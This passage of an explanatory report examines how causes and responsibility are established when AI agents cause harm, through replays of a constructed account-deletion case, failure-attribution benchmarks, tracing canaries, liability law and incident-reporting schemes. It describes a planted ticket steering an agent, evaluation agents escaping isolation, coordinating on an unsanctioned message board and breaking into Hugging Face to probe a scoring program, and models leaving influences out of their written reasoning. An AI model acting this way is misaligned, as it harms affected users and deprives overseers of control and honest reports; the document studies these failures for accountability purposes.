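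The lower row shows that the setting mattered too. With the old address, no customer would lose an account even if the agent followed the stranger's text exactly. The agent chose accounts by login date because of the ticket, and some of those accounts belonged to customers because of the setting. Replays can show that both contributed, but not how to divide the blame between the outsider and the colleague.

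The one deletion in the runs without the text suggests that the agent sometimes arrives at the 180-day rule by itself. If it had deleted customers in 16 of 20 runs with the text and 16 of 20 without it, the investigators would have had little reason to blame the ticket for the loss, even though an outsider had tampered with the ticket and the agent had read it.

### What a replay cannot prove

A replay estimates how often an agent does something under given conditions, but it can't recover what happened inside the model at 14:01:44. Models usually generate text partly at random, and hosted models can give different answers even with that randomness turned off, because of small numerical differences in how servers process requests. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same system can produce substantially different traces on the same task. In the constructed case, the original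 run could have been one of the few in which the agent would have chosen 180 days anyway.

When investigators rerun the agent without the planted text, they can reuse the recorded tool results only while it makes the same calls as before. If it searches for something else, they have no recorded result to give it. They then need working copies of every system it might consult, and a web page it read in the original run may have changed since.

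The vendor may also have withdrawn the model or updated it under the same name. The investigators could run its successor, but if the successor ignores the planted text, that would not rule out the text as the cause, because the successor may be better at resisting it. A company that uses an openly published model can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy.

When the model is unavailable for a replay, traces of earlier runs can provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose the agent had always worked on the live database, and twelve earlier cleanups had affected no customers. If the outsider's ticket was the only known difference in the thirteenth, it would be a likely cause of the harm.

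Replays also test only the causes somebody thinks of. If the 180-day rule also appeared on a web page the company never stored, nobody would know to vary that page in a replay.

### How well causes can be found from traces

Reading traces takes people a long time, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI models. The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on questions and got them wrong. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their annotations.

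Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2 percent of cases. On the shorter logs, a model that read the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing would have.

The answers were more useful when combined across many failures. In 58 failures of one hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A company with dozens of failures might therefore find its weakest agent this way, even if it couldn't trust the answer for any single incident.

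Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on cases from Who&When. On the short logs, which average nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 51 percent. On the longer logs, which average 29 steps, Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 percent of cases but found the right step in only 36 percent, compared with 39 percent for the older Opus 4.8. The percentages for the longer logs are consistent with a test set of only 28, in which case the two Claude models differ by one log in finding the step.

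*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 72.3 percent for identifying the responsible agent and 50.0 percent for the step across all 184 failures, the highest found here. It combines an existing method with a new filter that learns what steps in successful runs look like. The filter passes the most unusual fifth of a failed run, along with neighbouring steps, to a model that judges the cause. This helps with long traces, but the search in the deletion case looks like ordinary database work, so the filter might miss it.

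*FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in at most 29.1 percent of the long logs, but came within five steps of it in up to 53.4 percent. With an answer that close, an investigator may still have to read up to eleven steps of a run that averages 29.

Jin and colleagues trained a program on a model's internal activity, and it found the decisive step in 91.4 percent of cases on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. On the original benchmark, it found the step in 45.4 percent of the short logs and 33.3 percent of the long ones. For the newer benchmark, they had trained the program on other cases from the same collection. Those cases also seem easier, since random guessing finds the step in 25.7 percent of them, compared with 5.7 percent of the original's long logs. The lower scores are probably a better guide for a company with a new kind of incident and no large collection of labelled failures.

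Finding the cause of a failure depends on what the trace contains as well as on the method. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures along with the inputs each agent received. One method found the right step in 30 percent of cases with the full record, but in only 17 percent with just the agents' outputs. They also judge that people can't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures, because those logs lack the inputs. This is good evidence for keeping the text of a ticket, not just a note that the agent read one.

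Chen and colleagues also let a program rerun the agents from suspected steps, which raised its accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. The gain is modest compared with the constructed replay, but the program had to pick the suspected steps itself, while the company's investigators already had a ticket and a setting to vary. The experts who labelled these failures didn't always agree on the step either. Their agreement before discussion was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

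These benchmarks also leave out some of the causes that matter most here. Jin and colleagues, for example, consider only a model's own actions as possible causes. A program with a perfect score would trace the harm back only as far as the 14:01:44 search and would not name the outsider or the colleague who changed the setting. It could save the investigators some reading, but they would still have to find out what led to that search.

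### When names are missing from the record

Traces sometimes get separated from the work they describe. If somebody copies an agent's output into an email, the copy usually loses the record of which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides this information in the text itself. While an agent writes, its software slightly shifts its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later look for each agent's pattern.

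In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 percent of the text to the right agent. When the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, accuracy was between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for other methods. Picking an agent at random would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time, so if the measure simply counted correct names, the result would be no better than guessing. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than that. Nian and colleagues call the result non-trivial.

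The company has to build in the signal before the incident. Afterwards, an auditor can recover who wrote each passage and in what order, but not which agents had talked to each other. The method also can't repair an altered record. It would probably help little in the deletion case, because a short database command leaves an agent few words to choose between.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

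When someone asks an agent why it did something, as Crane did at PocketOS, the model receives the conversation so far as text and generates a plausible answer. It generally has no separate record of what led to its earlier output, so its answer is an interpretation of the same trace the investigators have, often with less surrounding evidence. The wording of the question also influences the answer. A model asked "Why did you ignore the rule?" may well say that it ignored the rule.

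Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, but it can still leave out the real cause. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did 39 percent of the time.

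The planted ticket could work the same way as those hints. The agent might write a sensible justification for choosing 180 days without mentioning the stranger's paragraph. Both models are old, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often, but investigators can't assume that the model they are examining does.

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in models that judge other agents' traces. On the short logs, a small model called Qwen 7B identified the right step in 14.3 percent of cases with the best prompt, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified it in 47.6 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have information about the failure that they don't express. This is weaker evidence about confessions, because the models weren't explaining their own actions. The classifier had also learned from labelled failures, so it may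 have found patterns that the model wasn't using.

The agent's own explanation can still give investigators a lead. If the agent attributes the 180-day rule to a ticket, they can open the ticket and run the replay. They can also test the explanation by giving the model the same trace without the planted paragraph and asking the same question. If the model gives the same explanation, the explanation doesn't depend on the ticket, and investigators can learn very little about the ticket from it.

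### When the victim sees only an unknown agent

When an agent overwhelms a shop's website with requests, the shop has no trace of the agent's run to replay and may not know whose agent it was. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor that hosts the model. The victim can see what the agent did but not who runs it, while the vendor has logs linked to customer accounts but doesn't know which session caused the harm.

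One proposal is to trace an agent to the account behind it with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that an authorised party, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts where the agent will read it. For example, a support desk might include an invented reference code in its reply to the agent. The authorised party notes the time and asks the vendor to search its logs from around then for the code. The vendor finds the matching session and account, and other customers' conversations stay private.

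The simple code works well against an operator who isn't hiding. In tests, the search recovered every code the researchers had placed in a conversation. But software that summarises or rewords incoming text can destroy a code, sometimes unintentionally. The researchers therefore also made canaries based on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a writing style. Many sessions will share one of these properties, but far fewer will share most of a secret set of five.

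The results below are for sets of five. The vendor had to find at least three of the properties in a conversation, or four in the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found after general rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% |

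An operator who knew the full list of possible properties could hide more conversations. Rewriting messages to target those properties cut the share of conversations found to 19.2 percent. In a separate test with nine properties, such rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, which would make the agent worse at its job.

A false-match rate of 1.5 percent is a bigger problem than it looks, because a vendor with 10,000 conversations open in the search window would match about 150 innocent ones. A stricter rule of six properties out of nine lowers the rate to 0.2 percent, or about 20 conversations, but the vendor then finds only 79 percent of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list of candidates for someone to review. Repeating the test with a new set of properties would shorten the list further.

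The researchers used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and their own hacking exercises rather than a vendor's live logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

All of this depends on the vendor, which has to keep the model's inputs, link them to accounts and agree to search them. A victim who can't tell which vendor is involved has to approach several. This method can't trace an agent that runs on its operator's own hardware. Even a correct match identifies only an account, and somebody may have stolen its key. The account may also belong to the maker of an agent product, who would then have to identify the customer.

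Chocron and colleagues accept any passage of the agent's input that is long enough and unique within the search window, so the victim doesn't always have to plant one. An unusual error message that the shop's server had sent to the agent might work, if the vendor still had the log.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A large case of this kind occurred in July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had approved the access. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began reconstructing the agents' actions from its own side. According to Chocron and colleagues, it had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was the source.

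The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, it found that a swarm of its agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI both ran the agents and hosted the model, so it had the evaluation's records and the model's logs. If one of its customers had run the agents, those records might have been split between two companies, neither of which knew about the break-in.

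OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day as reports by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

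When many agents are involved, it may be impossible to name one responsible agent. Under the definition used in Who&When, an error is decisive only if correcting it would have prevented the failure. If a second agent would have taken the same step a few minutes later had the first not taken it, neither agent's step would meet that definition, even though the group caused the harm.

The agents' motive is less certain than their part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Messages the agents exchanged during the attack are better evidence of motive than explanations requested afterwards, because investigators can check whether other agents acted on the messages. Investigators could also explain the scoring to the agents, repeat the evaluation, and see whether they still went looking for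 the scoring program. This would require a better-isolated environment than the original.

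## Deciding who answers for the harm

An investigation can establish what caused a deletion without settling who should answer for it. In the constructed replays, about 94 percent of the deletions depended on the planted text, and all of them depended on the wrong setting. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be shares of blame. Dividing the blame or the financial cost requires considering more than causes.

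The party that answers for harm also needn't be the one that caused it. In the United States and England, an employer generally has to compensate outsiders for its employees' negligence at work, even if it trained and supervised them well. Someone who contributed to the harm may owe nothing. If the colleague who changed the database address was following written instructions he had no reason to doubt, whoever wrote them is more accountable than he is.

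### The candidates

People arguing about responsibility usually ask who controlled the agent, who knew of the risk, who benefited from the work, who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. How much each question matters depends on the decision. Disciplining someone who had neither control nor knowledge would be unfair, but a customer seeking compensation has good reason to look for the party that profits from the agent and can pay.

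The engineer is the obvious candidate because her name is in the log. She started the run, chose the word "inactive", and could have asked for a list before letting the agent delete anything. But she didn't pick the accounts, may never have seen the ticket or the setting, gained little beyond a tidier database, and couldn't compensate 1,200 customers.

An approver has the last chance to stop a deletion. That is a strong reason to hold her responsible if she saw live customers on the list, but not if she saw only a description of the task. In the constructed case, the company asked nobody for approval, so there is no approver to hold responsible.

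On most of these considerations, the deployer bears the most responsibility. It set the agent's permissions, decided whether outsiders' tickets could reach it, and benefits from cheaper work. It also has a contract with the customers and can buy insurance. Its best defence is that it can't inspect or retrain the model. A small firm that buys an agent because the developer advertises guardrails may reasonably feel that it paid someone else to deal with this risk.

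The developer decides how the agent handles a vague instruction and whether it lists what it will delete before deleting it. The developer also hears about failures from many customers, so it may learn of a risk before any one deployer does. But it doesn't know which of a customer's databases is live and can't correct settings it doesn't see.

The model provider is sometimes the same company as the developer. It trained the model, and it can probably do the most to make the model better at ignoring planted text. But it is also the furthest from the task. Thousands of firms may connect the same model to tools they choose, and the provider had no say in whether this agent could delete customers.

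The owner of the system the agent acted on can add a delay or a way to undo commands, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. But the owner received a valid token and a permitted command, and it could hardly run a database if it had to investigate the purpose of every such request. In the deletion case, the engineer's company also owns the database, so it has no outside host to blame.

If a stranger planted the text, he deserves more blame than any of these parties. The company may never find him, though, and the customers will still have lost their accounts.

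American courts have a rough test for whether someone should have prevented a harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by its size, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose each of the 1,200 customers lost $1,000, for a total of $1.2 million, and one cleanup in a thousand goes this badly. The expected loss is $1,200 per cleanup. Looking up ten accounts beforehand might cost the deployer $10. The developer could instead spend $50,000 on a preview that flags any account with a paid invoice, which comes to $5 per cleanup if its customers run 10,000 cleanups in total. Both precautions cost far less than the expected loss, so leaving out either could be negligent, and the formula doesn't divide the loss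 between the two companies. Nobody has a good estimate of $P$ for agents, but in this example each precaution would still cost less than the expected loss if only one cleanup in 100,000 went wrong.

### When nobody chose the harm

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can be blamed for what a learning machine does. On his account, we can fairly hold a person responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The operator of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do, and its manufacturer didn't write the rules it now follows. Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, so he concluded that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

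His argument best fits the agent's reading of "inactive", because no person chose 180 days. It is less convincing as an account of the whole deletion. People at the company decided to let the agent delete accounts without showing anyone a list, and they could have known that it might misread a request. A dog owner who lets a dangerous dog off its lead can't predict whom it will bite, but few people would excuse her for that reason. The law can also make someone pay damages without finding them blameworthy.

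Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite error, in which blame falls on a person who had little control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, and much of the blame for the accident fell on them.

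The engineer in the deletion case could easily end up in the same position, because the borrowed token puts her name on every deletion. Amazon's "user error" explanation for the AWS interruption may be another example if the engineer who ran Kiro hadn't set up the role. Still, the nearest person sometimes deserves the blame. If the engineer in the deletion case had looked through the list, noticed the customers and let the agent continue, the idea of a crumple zone wouldn't excuse her.

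Organisations can avoid much of this trouble by naming an owner for each agent in advance. The owner would agree to explain what the agent does and to organise repairs when it goes wrong. Nobody would then have to prove that she chose the 180-day rule. This answers Matthias on accountability, though it doesn't make the owner morally guilty of something she couldn't foresee. But if she has no power over the agent, the organisation has only made her a crumple zone. She should at least be able to narrow the agent's permissions and switch it off without asking anyone.

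Many companies don't seem to have settled who is accountable when an AI agent causes harm. 1Password, which sells password and credential management software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms about this in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that their answers were scattered across the organisation. The largest shares it mentions are 24 and 19 percent, though it doesn't say whom those respondents named. Five percent named the agent itself, and 65 percent thought a different person should be responsible. The survey shows disagreement about current practice, but not which practice works better.

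Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, would hold whoever authorised the agent's access responsible, regardless of who typed the request. His employer is building a product that records who that person is, so he has an interest in the answer. The rule makes sense when an administrator gives an agent its own identity, because the administrator can limit its access. With a borrowed token, however, the engineer authorised the access herself, so under Meller's rule the responsible person is the one already named in the log.

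### Laws on software that acts for someone

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or what terms they had reached. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool generally answers for its results.

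If a company's agent orders 300 chairs instead of 30, the supplier can therefore probably hold the company to the order. Section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, provided the agent gave her no chance to correct it, she reports it promptly, and she neither keeps nor benefits from what she received. It doesn't cover mistakes made by a person's own agent, which fall under the general law of contract. The drafters expected that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts room to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

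The Act covers dealings between parties, so it would determine who pays for the chairs but not who answers for the deletion. Section 9 is still relevant to reading a log, because it allows any kind of proof of whose act a record was, including proof of how well a security procedure worked. A valid token is evidence of who acted, and the other side can dispute it with other evidence.

A Canadian case extends similar reasoning to bad information. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

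In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal interpreted Air Canada's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

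The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only supplied information, whereas the agent in the deletion case used an employee's access. But the reasoning still applies fairly well, because a customer has even less reason to care which program deleted her account than Moffatt had to care which part of the website misled him.

California has since barred a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants can still present evidence on causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

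The law removes a defence without creating liability. A customer suing in California would still have to prove her case against the engineer's company. The company could reply that a stranger planted the text or that the developer sold it a defective product, but not that the agent acted by itself. Foreseeability will probably cause the most dispute. The company is allowed to argue that nobody could have predicted that the agent would choose 180 days, but that argument is very close to the defence the statute forbids.

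### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law.

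The constructed token dates the deletion to 15 September 2026, so the old rules would apply. Suppose instead that a developer in the EU first sold the agent in January 2027. If the agent destroyed a customer's private data, such as family photographs, she could claim the resulting financial loss from the developer. She couldn't claim for data that she used professionally, and a business customer couldn't claim under the directive at all. If the company restored her photographs from a backup for free, she might have no loss to claim. An agent sold before the deadline can still come under the new rules if an update after the deadline substantially modifies it, because that counts as placing it on the market again.

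A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The customer would usually have to prove the defect, her damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can help by ordering the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets. The defendant can request evidence from her in the same way.

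Under the other rule, a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered, if the product breaches safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the customer has proved the defect and her damage is typical of it. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

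These rules fit an AI agent well, since a customer could hardly take a model apart to find its defect. But the order to disclose applies to the defendant, which in this example is the developer, while the engineer's company holds the agent trace. The customer might need other procedural rules to get the trace. The directive doesn't ordinarily make the company liable as a deployer, unless it has substantially modified the agent and so become its manufacturer.

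### Amazon v. Perplexity

A person can let an agent use her account on a site whose owner has barred the agent. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon's customers had allowed this, but Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it did not. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser and identify its agents. In November it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal law against hacking) and a similar California law.

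A district judge granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, ordering Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed because it hadn't authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction without deciding whose permission counts. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) instead considered who had accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that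 the Assistant is a tool, so it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help.

Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy at the hearing, in which the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Smith supported his own reading by pointing out that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity get in.

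The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court's reasoning points to the account holder, whose name an ordinary log would also show. But the ruling concerns access under two anti-hacking laws, not responsibility for every result. Smith expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and whether, on other facts, the company might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access.

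Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling didn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. On 20 September the company blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as relying more on contract law than on hacking law.

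If Meta's agent Muse breaks Amazon's rules by not identifying itself, the shopper using it may be the one in breach of contract, even though Meta designed the agent. Amazon's terms bind her and not Meta, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out, and Meta has said that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

The case against Perplexity was still open in December 2026. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The judge then cut part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

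### One log line and three answers

In the hypothetical deletion case, the engineer appears in the log line whichever history is true. The customers' position hardly changes either, because they had a contract with the engineer's company and the company lost their accounts. The history matters when the company assesses its own staff's responsibility and considers a claim against the agent's developer.

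| History | Main question for the company's staff | Likely strength of a claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reading | Who let the agent delete accounts without showing anyone a list? | Moderate, if a reasonable product would have asked what "inactive" meant |
| Planted ticket | Who let outsiders' text reach an agent that could delete accounts? | Uncertain, and dependent on what the developer promised about prompt injection |
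| Wrong setting | Who changed the database address, and who checked the change? | Weak, because the agent worked on the database that the company's setting named |

If the agent misread "inactive", the engineer shares some responsibility because she used a vague word. But ordinary requests are often vague, and the developer sells the agent as able to work from them. The company would have a better argument against the developer if it could show that the agent often guesses when it should ask. The developer would reply that the company had given the agent permission to delete live customers, which the job didn't need. A court could reasonably find both the company and the developer at fault.

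In the case of the planted ticket, the company might argue that the stranger's deliberate act broke the link between its own carelessness and the loss. In US negligence law, this argument generally fails if the company should have foreseen such an act. Help Net Security reports that 47 percent of the developers in 1Password's survey had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. The figure is self-reported and comes from a vendor with a product to sell, but even if the true share were half as large, the company could hardly call planted text unforeseeable. The developer would also have difficulty blaming the stranger under the EU directive, which doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product when a third party contributes to the damage.

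When the cause is the wrong setting, the company has the fewest outsiders to blame. The engineer bears little responsibility if she had good reason to expect the agent to use the test copy. The colleague who changed the address bears more, but a company that lets one person redirect an agent to live data should expect someone to do it by mistake eventually. AB 316 would make little difference, since the company's best explanation is its own mistake and it gains nothing by blaming the agent's autonomy.

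### How contracts and missing records move the loss

Contracts often determine who pays before anyone considers fault. Courts in the United States and England tend to restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a customer may have to rely mainly on her contract for compensation. Software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year.

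Suppose, as before, that each of the 1,200 customers lost $1,000, that each paid the company $240 a year, and that the company paid the developer $30,000 a year. Both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. If the developer is at fault and every claim succeeds up to its cap, the loss of $1.2 million falls as follows:

| Party | Calculation | Loss borne | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $1,200,000 − $288,000 | $912,000 | 76% |
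| The engineer's company | $288,000 − $30,000 | $258,000 | 21.5% |
| The agent's developer | $30,000 | $30,000 | 2.5% |

The developer pays least even though it caused the harm in this example. The company could have negotiated an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover the company's losses, but a small business customer may have little chance of getting one. Courts may also refuse to enforce a cap against consumers or after serious misconduct. The EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a customer with a valid claim for her photographs could sue the developer directly despite these caps.

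When records are missing, a loss usually stays with whoever first bore it, because the party making a claim has to prove it. The customer can show that her account is gone without the agent trace, but the company needs the trace to recover anything from the developer. If the trace is missing, the developer can suggest that a planted ticket or a wrong setting was to blame, and the company may not be able to prove otherwise, in which case it would lose even the $30,000.

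A modest record can be enough if the other side offers nothing. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot.

Deleting records deliberately is risky. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court act when a party loses irreplaceable electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them for a lawsuit it should have expected. The court can order measures to repair the disadvantage to the other side, but it can presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes traces after 30 days is probably safe until it has reason to expect a claim, which in the deletion case would be soon after the first customer complained.

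These rules help less when the records never existed. A developer that keeps no logs has nothing to disclose, so an EU court may be unable to presume a defect from a refusal to disclose, and the customer would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. If a deployer has no traces, its customers may struggle to prove that it was careless, but it will struggle just as much to prove anything against its supplier.

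## Reporting the incident

After the deletion in the constructed example, the engineer's company may have to describe the incident to other people before it knows the cause. Its security staff open an incident record that afternoon, and the form probably has required fields for who acted and what they did. The database log contains only the engineer's name. If the staff copy it into the form, they attribute the deletion to her before anyone has opened the ticket or checked the agent's settings.

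### Actor and action in VERIS

Verizon maintains the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), a widely used scheme for incident records. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* adapts it for the state's agencies.

VERIS requires an actor for every incident. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) lists three main categories: external, internal (employees, contractors, interns and other staff) and partner (suppliers, hosting companies and other business contacts). External actors include criminals and former employees, but also "Mother Nature" and random chance, so an actor doesn't have to be a person. An agent that the company runs with an employee's token still doesn't fit any category well. An analyst could enter the engineer as an internal actor or the agent's developer as a partner, but either entry would name a party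 that didn't pick the accounts.

The analyst must also choose at least one of seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. If the agent misread "inactive", the likely entry is an internal actor and an error. If the cause was the wrong setting, the entry would be the same, but the actor would be the colleague who changed the database address. If a stranger planted the text, the actor is external and the action is hacking, or perhaps social, although VERIS uses that category for deceiving people and the stranger deceived a program.

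VERIS leaves out anyone whose only part in a breach was a contributory error, such as an employee who misconfigures an application that someone else then attacks. This makes sense for statistics, because most attacks depend on someone's earlier mistake. But the constructed timeline includes both a planted ticket and a wrong setting. An analyst might list the stranger who planted the ticket and omit the colleague who changed the setting, even though no customer would have lost an account without that change.

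An analyst who can't tell whether the actor was internal, external or a partner can enter "unknown". This is the right entry for the company on the first afternoon, although a manager who has already seen the engineer's name 3,000 times in the log may disagree.

### Error, misuse and insider

"Error" is the mildest of the likely labels and is partly true in two of the three histories. But it doesn't distinguish between the histories, which need different repairs. If the form contains only "internal, error" and the engineer's name, it suggests that she made the mistake.

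VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines misuse as using entrusted resources or privileges in a way that nobody intended, which is what the agent did with the engineer's token. But readers will probably take the word to imply malice. Verizon's *Privilege Misuse* calls the category "the malicious Internal actor pattern" and gives money as the motive in 64 percent of the breaches it counts, so an accidental deletion filed there would be grouped with thefts by employees.

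CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an "insider threat" in *Defining Insider Threats* as the potential for an insider to use authorised access or knowledge of an organisation to harm it. The label correctly records that the access was authorised, but the insiders in this definition are people, so it attributes the agent's action to the engineer.

*Our Approach*, by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, criticises the habit of calling every insider without malice "negligent", which implies blame. MITRE separates negligent employees from mistaken ones and from those whom an adversary has outsmarted. The colleague who changed the setting may have been mistaken. With the planted ticket, the stranger outsmarted the agent rather than the engineer, who may never have seen his text. MITRE warns that sending a mistaken or outsmarted employee for remedial training, or reporting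 her to her supervisor, can create more risk.

### A valid account without an intruder

MITRE also publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. It isn't a reporting form, but security staff often label incidents with its entries. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) covers adversaries who "obtain and abuse credentials of existing accounts". The deletion was done through a valid account, but in two of the histories there is no adversary. In the third, the stranger never obtained the engineer's token. He got an agent that already held it to use it for him.

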